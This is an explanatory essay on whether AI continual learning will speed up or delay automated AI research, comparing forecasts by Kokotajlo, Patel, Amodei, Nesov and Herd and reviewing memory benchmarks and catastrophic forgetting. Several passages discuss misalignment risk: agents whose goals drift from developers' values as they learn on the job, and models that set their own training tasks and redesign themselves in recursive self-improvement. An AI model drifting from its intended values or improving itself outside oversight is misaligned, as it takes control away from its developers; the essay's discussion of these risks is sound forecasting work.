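The method fails when the experience can't be gathered in parallel. Kokotajlo's example is winning a war, since a company can't send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. A reader who replied to his June comment thought the problem was much more common. The reader wrote that construction zones are full of small details that nobody knows how to train into a model, and that most economic work, including AI research, is like that.

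AI research probably involves both skills with quick, frequent feedback, like coding, and skills with rare or slow feedback, like fighting a war. A company can run thousands of small experiments a day and learn from all of them. But it can carry out only a few of its largest training runs in a year, and it may take years to find out whether it was right to pursue one line of research over another.

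Greenblatt also expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job, because developers can build many training environments, use a lot of computing where feedback is scarce, and teach a skill once for every copy to use. He thinks companies haven't put more effort into reinforcement learning during deployment because easier improvements exist elsewhere. He also thinks better continual learning may well grow out of in-context learning, perhaps with models that reason in numbers instead of words. He warns that this would greatly increase the risk of misaligned AI.

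Greenblatt accepts this order, but his own median is roughly 2032, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to Kokotajlo's dates. His comparison is also with the *best* human learners, and weaker forms of continual learning could arrive well before automated research and help bring it about.

### Can a poor learner discover how to learn?

Patel's objection that a system without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to solve this problem applies to the whole idea that automated AI research will come first and then produce continual learning. He compares the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and expects to make it up in volume.

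People can build systems with abilities they lack themselves, so the objection is weaker than it sounds if it means that an inventor must already have the ability in question. The programmers who wrote the first chess engines to beat a world champion could not have beaten him themselves. The objection also leaves out the people who, in Kokotajlo's account, still choose what to study at the start, while AI writes the code and runs more of the experiments. The AI has to make that process several times faster, but it doesn't have to replace those people right away.

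Kokotajlo claims that crude forms of continual learning are enough to automate research, and that automated research then produces better ones. He doesn't claim that research can be automated without any continual learning. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he calls continual learning and data efficiency the two most plausible limits on current methods. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to the human level, though he thinks that level could also be only a few years away. He lists things that might make up for the gap: regular weight updates, very large collections of files, quick training on new tasks, and data from all deployed agents. Several of these are forms of continual learning on the broad definition.

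A stronger argument for Patel's view is that research may be a job people learn only by doing it. Someone who has run hundreds of experiments has a feel for which results to distrust and which ideas are worth a month of work. Forecasters call this research taste. Even in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain struggles to train it because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data, and human researchers remain useful for their taste after AI has taken over the coding. If taste has to come from years of experience, AI without continual learning could get stuck at this stage.

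There is some early evidence against that. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, one forecaster cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste. The results suggest that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released in July 2026, matches human experts on the group's tasks. But current training works best on tasks with checkable answers, as these have, and they don't test whether a model can choose a research programme that pays off two years later.

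Kokotajlo and Patel each have to show different things depending on how much automated coding alone can speed up research. *AI 2027* estimates a fourfold speedup, which would cut ten years of work to two and a half. Kokotajlo would then be roughly right even if AI never developed good research taste. If waiting for experiments limits the speedup to 1.5 times, the same work would take almost seven years, and Kokotajlo would be right only if AI also took over choosing the experiments. Patel's objection is strong only in this second case, and even then he would have to show that companies can't train taste centrally, as they have trained coding.

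Kokotajlo also has to show that the speed-up applies to continual learning. To find out whether a system is still improving after six months on the job, researchers need either six months or a convincing way to simulate them. Faster coding shortens the simulation but not a real six-month trial.

### Where continual learning appears in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project turned its reasoning into a quantitative model in December 2025. Much of it concerns effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result, effective compute doubles. The forecasters divide the path to superintelligence into three stages:

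- *Automating coding.* In the original version, they extended the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. They then guessed what length corresponds to an automated coder.
- *Automating research taste.* AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments until it matches the top human researcher and can do all the work of AI research.
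- *The intelligence explosion.* AI improves itself, and the outcome depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In simplified form, the model's equation for progress in software is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\beta} R$$

where $S$ is the efficiency of AI software and $R$ is research effort, which depends on research taste and the number of experiments the company can run. $\beta$ sets how quickly discoveries get harder. As $S$ rises, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain.

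With the median settings of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, improvements in research taste alone would not produce runaway progress, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings do get faster in 38% of simulations, though. Kokotajlo's argument about continual learning can still hold in the median case, because it only requires research to run several times faster for a year or two, not to keep accelerating indefinitely.

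The project's account of its model does not list continual learning among the quantities. The forecasters mention it when they discuss the method they call intuition, where they group it with common sense and original thinking as things each person has to weigh by judgement. Any progress on continual learning enters the calculation as part of the general improvement in algorithms. If it helps AI complete longer coding tasks, it also affects the trend in task length.

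The 2026 update added two other ways to estimate the date of the automated coder. One extrapolates from growth in company revenue, and the other, which the forecasters prefer, from growth in coding uplift, meaning how much faster software engineers work with AI. An opinion like Patel's would fit into the model's distribution of coding tasks by difficulty, which may have a long tail of tasks that AI masters only much later. Work that requires months of familiarity with a project could sit in this tail. But the forecasters set the curve so that AI eventually does every coding task, because they consider it unrealistic that people would stay ahead at some of them forever. They therefore assume that AI will overcome any obstacle from poor learning and are uncertain only about when.

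All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is less reassuring about continual learning, because each method extends recent growth. If growth stalled because AI couldn't learn on the job, all three would be wrong together. The forecasters do account for the effect of poor learning today, since an engineer who has to explain the same project to an AI every morning gets less uplift. But they can't tell from the trend whether that effect will keep shrinking. One of them raises the same worry about poor judgement and misaligned behaviour in AI systems. He notes that the numbers already include the effect of these problems so far, but that the trend could slow if they prove harder to reduce than other obstacles.

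METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a similar limitation. METR, which measures how capable AI systems are, based it on the AI Futures model but cut the parameters from 33 to 8 and chose conservative assumptions. At current rates of growth in computing and algorithms, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. This suggests that near-complete automation doesn't depend on the AI Futures model's more aggressive assumptions, though it still depends on existing trends continuing. Late 2032 is also about when Patel expects human-like learning, so on that schedule automated research would have little time to bring continual learning forward.

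Leaving out continual learning could also make the forecasts too slow, because the sudden discovery of a good method could push progress above the trend. Kokotajlo wonders whether to represent new approaches as a yearly chance that the slope changes. Continual learning might also affect the model's treatment of data, which the forecasters assume improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks modeling data more fully would push the dates back a little. In December 2025 he moved his own median for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown errors. Anyone who shares Patel's view would have to make a similar correction by hand, with no basis in the model for choosing its size.

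## The view that it is nearly solved, and the reply that the early form will be weak

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI can transform the economy without continual learning. He also thinks AI companies have a good chance of solving continual learning soon. If they do, the long wait that Patel expects will not happen, and it will not take automated researchers to find the method, as it does in Kokotajlo's story.

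### What Amodei and Douglas predicted

Amodei answered Patel's criticism on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025 (transcript in Singju Post, 2025). The host read him Patel's remark that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box. Amodei first replied that models could have a very large effect on the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He imagined a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who couldn't read new textbooks or absorb any new information. That would be a serious handicap, he said, but ten million such biologists would still make a lot of discoveries.

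He then explained why he didn't expect the handicap to last. Models already learn within a session, and he saw no reason why a session couldn't hold 100 million words, his rough figure for what a person hears in a lifetime. The difficulty, he said, was running such a model for users. He also mentioned updating the weights, with an inner loop where the model learns during one task and an outer loop where it learns across many. Reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, he recalled, until reinforcement learning solved it. He said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems", though the publication Transformer later left out the "maybe" when quoting him.

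He didn't describe the evidence, so outsiders can judge only from the comparison with reasoning. That precedent is encouraging, but reasoning improved fastest on problems whose answers a program can check. It's much harder to check whether an assistant has learned its employer's taste after six months.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and gave a date. On No Priors' podcast episode *The 2026 AI Forecast* (19 December 2025), he predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", as quoted by Transformer.

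Amodei told Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job. He saw "a good chance" of success "within the next year or two", which means by February 2027 or 2028.

He kept this separate from his better-known forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning many AI systems as able as Nobel Prize winners. He put 90% on that happening within ten years and had a roughly 50/50 hunch that it would take one to three. He thought it might not need continual learning, because broad training gives a model more knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning is like a weaker, shorter version of learning on the job. He said the two together "may just be enough". He wasn't certain, but he expected them to get most of the way there and to earn AI companies trillions of dollars.

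Amodei also answered Patel's argument that buying practice environments for separate skills makes no sense if a human-like learner is close. He said Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of writing and didn't generalise well, whereas GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet and did. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as the tasks become more varied. Amodei describes this as the plan, which one of Patel's readers had suggested as a possibility.

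Amodei and Patel came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed programming. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a written memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since a new programmer might need six months to understand a codebase that the model had simply read.

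Patel and Amodei partly disagree about how much of a job is written down. Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years. The AI would study the old interviews and edit history, read what viewers said online and question the staff. He thought one obstacle was that models use computers unreliably, but that their scores on a standard test of computer use had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year. His answer assumes that an AI can learn from records and from asking people what a human editor learns from months of practice.

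### Leaving it out for safety

Amodei was more doubtful about continual learning when he spoke to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, in the same month. Douthat asked whether millions of AI agents might drift away from the values their developers had given them. Amodei said frozen weights make this easier to manage because each copy is the same agent, even though the copies meet a huge variety of situations. He said agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems, meaning new ways for their goals to diverge from what people intended.

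He said he was skeptical that continual learning is "necessarily needed", and suggested that people might make AIs safe "by not having them do continual learning". An international treaty could rule out continual learning while allowing other paths. He had a lot of doubts about such a treaty but didn't think it was "dead on arrival".

This is compatible with Anthropic's work on the problem, though there is some tension between them. The proposal also depends on his economic forecast. A country that gives up continual learning loses little if frozen models can do nearly everything. But if Patel is right that they can only do pieces of jobs, the country would give up most of the value of AI, and every signatory would have a strong reason to cheat.

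### How Douglas's prediction stands

As of early December 2026, Douglas's prediction has a few weeks left to come true. The phrase "in a satisfying way" is imprecise, so whether he is right depends on what he meant by solving continual learning.

His case is strongest if notes and long contexts count as continual learning. Coding agents carry instructions and lessons from one session to the next, and many programmers find them very useful. But Pathways AI, a newsletter, wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI agents still struggled to absorb new knowledge from their users. It said that all their continual learning relied on stored text and that the results were often clumsy. For example, Claude might answer a question about fruit flies and then explain how the answer related to the user's job search.

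If solving continual learning means that a model keeps learning from its work by updating its weights, the prediction has so far failed. No large AI company appears to have released a general-purpose model that does this. The self-editing model that The Rio Times covered in late November was a university experiment on maths problems, and three smaller versions of it either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. Pooled learning across a million copies, which would matter most for a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, is even further off.

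This failure is weak evidence about Amodei's own prediction, which runs to February 2028. It fits his other claim quite well, as does Karpathy's switch to AI agents.

### The case that context is enough

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the optimists' reasoning before arguing against it. During training, models learn roughly a millionth as much from each example as people do. But a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so this inefficiency may not matter. How well the finished model learns within a session matters more, and that has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of work could fit into the model's context.

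Amodei's figures suggest roughly how long that context would have to be. He told Patel that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold days of human learning, and that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. Six months would take about 26 million tokens if a million cover a week, or about 90 million if they cover only two days. Transformer put the longest contexts at one to two million tokens early in 2026, so they would have to be 13 to 90 times longer.

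Contexts have grown that much before. Patel pointed out that they went from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo, a factor of 64, but he thought they had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei replied that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers it with long ones. Long contexts also take more memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token, so a context 50 times as long needs roughly 50 times the storage on standard designs. Amodei regards both as engineering problems, but they could still make it too expensive for an employer to give every AI worker six months of context.

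Notes make the problem smaller. The approach that goes by the name of prosaic continual learning has the model keep two kinds of record. Short memories, such as "this company prefers German", stay in the context all the time. Longer documents go into files that the model opens when it needs them. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, a task needs 500,000 of them, and the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each. The memories then fill the remaining space in

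$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then the developer may have released a better model, which would take over the notes and shorten them. A thousand tokens per task is a lot, since most memories could just record where to find a document. At 100 tokens per task, the space would last 500 days.

Current models write poor notes partly because the task is hard. A model has to work out which of the things it knows came from the job and which a fresh copy would know anyway, and then guess how that copy will read the note. Developers could train this ability directly. After a task, the model writes notes $m$, and new copies use them to attempt $k$ further tasks. The developer rewards the model for

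$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i - \lambda\,|m|$$

where $r_i$ is the score on task $i$, $|m|$ is the length of the notes and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. Most of the further tasks would resemble the original. A few would be unrelated, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes, which might cure the fruit-fly problem. This is only a sketch of a method, but it uses the kind of training that AI companies already do.

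Mowshowitz would bet that Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Anthropic model in February 2026, could learn most of a video editor's tasks in six months if Patel gave it as much attention as he gives a new employee. It would need copious notes and some continuing supervision. Patel would be using a newer model by the end of the six months. Mowshowitz takes this as an argument against putting the lessons into the weights, since a company that replaces its model every two months would have to teach each new one again. He also wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that models stuck at about their current level would still have a "transformational impact".

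Dean Ball and Samuel Hammond, who both work on AI policy, take a similar view. Ball gives the example of a coding agent that reuses lessons from an old project, so its user benefits from the earlier work even though the agent's weights haven't changed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that continual learning is a distraction that AI researchers find irresistible. He expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the argument to the development of aeroplanes, which engineers built with powerful engines and fixed wings without having to copy the way birds flap.

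If this view is right, continual learning shouldn't change a takeoff forecast that extends past trends in AI's abilities. Contexts have been getting longer and notes better for years, so those trends already include the benefit. Adding a jump for the year when someone "solves" continual learning would count the same progress twice. There is also no reason to add a delay, because AI progress would look much the same whether or not any company ever announced a solution.

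The weak point of prosaic continual learning, as in Patel's saxophone analogy, is that notes pass on information better than skill. Its supporters accept that real gains in intelligence would have to wait for the next model, but they think a new model every few months is soon enough.

### Nesov's distinction between shallow and deep learning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting online, expects context-based continual learning to arrive but thinks it will do little to bring AGI closer, because the two main stages of training produce different kinds of ability.

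Nesov thinks that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives it general but shallow abilities. Reinforcement learning gives a model deep and creative ability, but only in the skills it practises. Developers used to struggle to make reinforcement learning work for most skills. It now works for a wide variety of them because developers start from a pretrained model, but people still choose the skills by hand before release. Models are therefore very good at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. As evidence of the depth, Nesov cites AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. He thinks even fairly small models could do this.

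He argues that in-context learning adapts a model only at a shallow level. An agent with an unlimited context would remember everything about a job but still not develop the deep skills the job requires. To develop those, it would need reinforcement learning on the obscure things specific to that job.

| | Weak form | Strong form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the system learns | Long contexts and notes | It practises new skills and trains on the results |
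| Depth of the new ability | Like pretraining | Like reinforcement learning |
| Effect on AGI dates in 2026–2028 | Little or none | Could be large |
| Effect on recursive self-improvement | Small at first | Could unlock it |

Whether a system is a shallow learner depends on whether it has practised the skill, which isn't quite the same as whether it learns in its weights or its context. An agent that changed its weights only to remember last week's meetings would still be a shallow learner. Nesov expects the first products that change weights to train perhaps a hundredth of them or fewer, because a company runs many users' requests through one shared model at once and would lose that efficiency if every user had a full model. He thinks such small updates could make a model almost as capable as full ones would.

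He expects the weak form to make AI more useful and put more people out of work, which would bring in money for much larger training systems by 2028 to 2030 and make politicians and the public take AGI more seriously. But he doesn't think it would bring AGI into 2026–2028 if AGI wasn't already going to arrive then. He says less about later years, when more computing power will let developers try other ideas. He isn't entirely consistent about the money, because elsewhere he says that even the growth in revenue might be modest, since agents with very long contexts would still be bad at their first day in a new job.

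Pathways AI gives his account some support. It reports that companies have tried hard to make reinforcement learning generalise beyond tasks with checkable answers and that this "does not appear to be hugely paying off". It also says that even within software engineering, models show worse judgement than an intern in many areas. Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation beyond tasks with checkable answers. Neither gave measurements, so both claims are informed impressions, though Amodei is better placed to judge his own company's models.

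Patel adds a practical reason why deep skills remain patchy. It's easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, yet AI has improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding. He thinks this is partly because developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project to practise on, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout without Amazon blocking them. Instead, they have to build copies of common websites and applications, which takes a lot of labour. A model that trained itself would face the same problem, because it would need somewhere to practise as well as a way to learn.

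Nesov's strong form, a model that sets its own training tasks, would remove people from this process. He thinks this would probably be enough for AI to start redesigning its own architecture, which is the most powerful kind of recursive self-improvement. He suggests the strong form may not be far away, because if developers can already train almost any specialised skill by hand, perhaps all that remains is to automate something that works. He also thought a significant advance in 2026 was unusually likely, because new hardware would allow larger models just as researchers were turning to continual learning. He allows that the weak form could gradually improve into the strong one.

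Nesov thinks that even without either form of continual learning, frozen models would probably be enough for an industrial explosion that builds more than 400 terawatts of data centres by 2050, about twenty times the rate at which the world uses energy today. He sees a possible advantage in the industrial explosion coming first. Frozen models might stay reasonably well aligned as they became more capable, and they might then handle recursive self-improvement more carefully than human researchers who had stumbled on a breakthrough. This is close to the path Amodei suggested to Douthat, though Nesov doesn't consider it safe.

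### Can weak learning fill the gaps?

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher, thinks Nesov underestimates limited forms of continual learning. He wrote that continual learning "might be the missing piece for takeoff" because it can "fill arbitrary gaps". An AI with a fixed set of skills is limited by its weakest necessary skill, but one that can learn on the job, even slowly, can work on whichever weakness is holding it back. Its developers don't have to foresee which one that will be.

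Herd's main example is executive function, the ability to plan, check one's work and notice when an approach isn't working. People learn it slowly and painfully, and he thinks models with memory could learn it too. He has argued that language models may be close to AGI and mainly need memory, better executive function and somewhat better underlying models. He cites Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes scientific theories and improves them by criticising its own work, as a sign that software around a model can partly make up for the model's poor judgement. He thinks researchers can probably improve existing memory systems enough without a breakthrough.

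Another participant in the discussion objected that continual learning would greatly lengthen the tasks AI can complete, which would matter a great deal for the many forecasts that extrapolate task length. Suppose each hour of work carries a fixed chance of a mistake that ruins the task. An agent that halves that chance by learning not to repeat its errors can work for about twice as long before it fails, even if it becomes no cleverer.

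Nesov answers that some failures don't come from missing information. An agent can avoid a known mistake after reading about it, but if it lacks research taste, reading about its last ten failures may not help much. Both sides are right about some tasks, and the forecast depends on which kind of failure is more common in AI research. A note can often prevent a programming error, but it probably can't prevent a poor choice of experiment.

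Herd and Nesov agree that the early versions will be limited. Herd hopes these will alarm people before the technology becomes dangerous, but he thinks the gap between a useful version and one good enough for takeoff could be "a few months". Others in the discussion doubted that people would notice. One described a university professor who offered students extra credit in February 2024 for correcting ChatGPT whenever it failed to name him as the leading expert in his field. He believed their corrections would change the model's answers for everyone, and people who already think AI learns from its conversations won't be shocked when it starts to.

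Weak continual learning could also be a poor use of computing power. A company that uses its computing power to update models for each customer can't also use it to train its next model. If ordinary reinforcement learning would have improved the next model more, an early form of continual learning could arrive on time and still slow progress slightly.

### What would tell them apart

An experiment could separate Nesov's view from Herd's. Researchers would choose a skill that the developer hadn't trained, and give an agent months of work that needs it, with long contexts and the best available notes. They would keep the underlying model the same throughout, because otherwise a new release could produce the improvement. They would also train a second copy of the model on the skill by reinforcement learning. If $p_0$ is the success rate at the start, $p_c$ the rate after months of context-based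 learning and $p_r$ the rate after reinforcement learning, then

$$G = \frac{p_c - p_0}{p_r - p_0}$$

is the share of the possible improvement that context alone achieved. If an agent starts at 20%, reaches 35% with its notes and would reach 80% with training, $G$ is 0.25.

Nesov's account implies that $G$ will be small for skills that need depth and will level off early, however many notes the agent collects, while Herd's implies that $G$ will keep rising and that the agent will manage longer and longer tasks. The "context is enough" position holds only if $G$ is close to 1 on the skills that make up most jobs. The result would depend heavily on the skill tested, so the test should include something like choosing research ideas as well as learning a company's procedures.

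Companies can run this test more easily than outsiders, who usually don't know which skills a model practised before release. Outsiders could instead watch for an agent that becomes good at an unfamiliar kind of work without people building practice tasks for it. If the agent did this using only notes, Nesov would be wrong about how shallow the weak form is. If it built the practice tasks and trained on them itself, that would be his strong form, and by his argument forecasters should then expect recursive self-improvement much sooner.

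## How close the methods are

Whether continual learning could arrive by February 2028, as Amodei expects, depends on which kind he means. Agents with frozen weights can already carry useful lessons from one task to the next, though the gains are modest and may not last. Methods that change the weights after release are further behind. Researchers understand much of why such changes damage old abilities and can prevent a good part of the damage, but mostly in models far smaller than commercial ones.

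### How an agent learns from notes

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory method for agents that browse websites or fix software. The weights never change. For each task, the system goes through the same loop:

1. The agent searches its memory for entries about similar tasks and adds the closest matches to its instructions.
2. It attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
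4. The system writes new entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation. Successes produce strategies, and failures produce warnings.
5. It adds the entries to the memory.

The entries leave out the details of each click so that they can be used in other situations. For example, an entry might be a reminder to check whether a list continues on another page before counting its items.

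The researchers tested the method on about 680 tasks from WebArena, a set of working imitation websites that includes a shop and a forum. In a version that uses more compute, the agent makes five attempts at each task and compares them when it writes its memories.

| Success rate on WebArena | No memory | ReasoningBank | With five attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
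| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

The agents also took fewer steps. These gains are real, but they come from 2025 models, and agents that were bad at using the web remained bad at it. On the few tasks that involved several websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 0% to only 3.4%. That fits Nesov's view that notes help most when the model already has the underlying skill. The method also depends on judging outcomes correctly, because an agent that mistakes a failure for a success will store bad advice.

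### Does performance keep rising?

If an agent is learning on the job, its memory should help more as it fills up. *MemGuard* (2026) reports this pattern on WebArena and a similar set of web tasks. An agent using ReasoningBank gradually overtakes one with no memory. An agent using MemGuard, a newer method that stores a checker's verdicts with the memories, pulls further ahead late in the run.

Results look worse in much longer runs. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) tested four memory designs over 5,000 episodes, about twelve times longer than any earlier run its authors could find. At ten tasks a day, the longest earlier run would cover about 40 days of work, whereas Patel's video editor took six months to become good. Agents that wrote memories from their own responses got worse over long runs, while the same agent with a fixed memory stayed steady. New entries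 tended to make the memory more uniform, which made it harder for the agent to pick out the right entry. How crowded the memory had become didn't predict the collapse, so it's hard to know when to clean it up.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a similar result for memories that a language model repeatedly condenses. They help at first, then stop helping, and eventually leave the agent worse off than if it had no memory. The harm grows with the total amount of rewriting and doesn't come from any single bad entry. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) distinguishes several causes of such decline, including detail lost in summaries, confusion between similar entries, and facts that have since changed. Fixing only one of these causes is unlikely to stop the decline.

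These findings weaken the case that notes already amount to learning on the job, but they don't refute it. A developer could keep the original records and have each new model rebuild the notes from them, so errors would build up for only a few months at a time. This approach would need to be tested over a long period.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It proposes a second loop, in which the agent's results also change its rules for storing and using memories. If this worked, it would improve the learning procedure $\varphi$ as well as the ability $\theta$, which would be a modest kind of recursive self-improvement even though the weights stay frozen.

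### What the benchmarks show

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) scored AI models on a range of human mental abilities and gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0% for long-term memory storage, which it defines as the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Its examples include recalling the name of someone met yesterday and remembering a user's preferences. A product with a memory feature can do some of this by looking up saved text, so the zeros describe the models better than the products people use.

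The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked experts what still prevents AI from automating most intellectual work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists eight limitations, including adaptability, or learning on the job. Some experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. AISI expects progress to come from better use of long contexts or from quick changes to a model's weights, and it suggests watching for self-training models moving from the laboratory into real use. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, leaves open how much of any further progress will require new research and how much will come from more computing power.

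Most memory tests ask whether a system can recall something. By 2026, researchers were also testing whether experience made it better at its work. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave each system a series of related problems, then gave it the same problems with its memory wiped before each one. They measured the gain as

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

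where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the best possible one. A system that averages 40 out of 100 with its memory wiped and 55 with its memory intact has a gain of 25%.

In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so learning how the database works helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of what the system has learned wrong.

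Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in context, had the largest average gain across six kinds of work, at 25.4%. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, though the margins of error overlap. Systems often repeated early mistakes despite feedback. They learned a fair amount when forecasting sales, but almost nothing when drawing conclusions from a series of medical studies.

Keeping the whole history usually worked better than using a special memory system. With GPT-5.4, it produced a gain of 20.1%, compared with 8.6% for ACE, a method that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much. Another memory system, Mem0, roughly matched the full history on gain but had a lower overall score. The ranking of memory methods depends on the task, however. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), ACE tied for first place on simulated household tasks with 97.8%, well ahead of ReasoningBank's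 85.1%.

The result partly supports Amodei's faith in long contexts. But most of the series had only tens of problems, so the history was short compared with six months in a job. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any methods that change the model's weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses newer models and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 projects, each with five assignments that the agent must pass in order. In one project, an engineer has to decide which bug fixes an old computer chip needs, test them, get them past a security review and write up the chip's faults for customers. Assignments average about 27 requirements, and the agent fails an assignment if it misses any of them.

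The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise a failed attempt once. It finished 28 of the 120 projects. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 33.17%. The software around a model also made a large difference. With the same six models, one agent program averaged 28.17% and another averaged 16.75%.

Such low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents are poor learners. If an agent fails the second assignment, the remaining three count as failures even though it never sees them. Opus 5 passed about 86% of the first assignments and 70% of the fifth assignments it reached. But later assignments have more requirements, and Opus 5 reached them only in projects that suited it, so comparing the two rates reveals little about whether it learns. As the exam's creators acknowledge, researchers would have to run the exam again, wiping the agent's memory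 before each project, to measure what experience adds.

### Does experience make AI a better researcher?

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, using machine learning problems, the kind of work that matters most for recursive self-improvement. They gave five agents series of three to five problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, files and code from earlier problems. In the other, it started afresh each time.

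Agents with experience found good solutions sooner. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led agents without experience by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience than without it. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly worse on average with experience.

The researchers' main measure averages the best score so far over the whole half hour and counts it as zero until the agent has a valid solution. By this measure, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, gained 21.3 points, Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.9, Opus 5 gained 7.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1. A faster start may explain much of this. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier when it had experience, and having a 70-point solution that much earlier is worth

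$$\frac{9.2}{30} \times 70 \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

even if the agent never finds a better one.

Qin and colleagues also tested the lessons separately from everything else the agent carried over. Some agents received relevant agent-written lessons, some received shuffled lessons, and others received none. Relevant lessons changed where agents started and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result. They conclude that keeping experience and using it well are different abilities.

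This is evidence against the idea that notes alone will give AI research taste, but a person wouldn't develop taste from half an hour and five problems either. Most comparisons used only one pair of runs, and on the artificial problems the benefit of experience usually grew after the first one. For forecasters, the time saved may matter more than the final scores. If a company runs thousands of small experiments, agents that reach a good answer sooner could speed up its research even if they never find a better one.

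### Why new training damages old abilities

All the systems in these benchmarks learned with frozen weights. To put experience into the weights, developers first have to deal with catastrophic forgetting.

In each training step, the algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the current examples. This list of effects is the gradient. The algorithm then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that reduces the error, which also changes the old abilities. If $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient for the new material, $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient for something the model could already do and $\eta$ the size of the step, the error on the old ability changes by about

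$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

When the gradients for the old and new material point the same way, their dot product is positive and learning the new material improves the old ability. When they are at right angles, the old ability barely changes. When they point in opposite directions, learning the new material makes the model worse at the old task. This also happens in the original training, but there the model keeps seeing the old material, which repairs the damage. That repair doesn't happen when developers later train on new material alone.

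*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this explanation by dividing questions into those a model could answer and those it couldn't, then training the model on the second group. The model learned the new answers but lost some of the old ones, mostly those whose gradients conflicted strongly with the gradients of the new material.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to a more specific place. A model has a set of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which it uses to score that word as the next one in the text. The gradient for the score of word $j$ is

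$$p_j - y_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gave the word, and $y_j$ is 1 if the word really came next and 0 if it didn't. For a word that never appears in the new material, $y_j$ is always 0. Every step therefore pushes its score down, and no step pushes it up.

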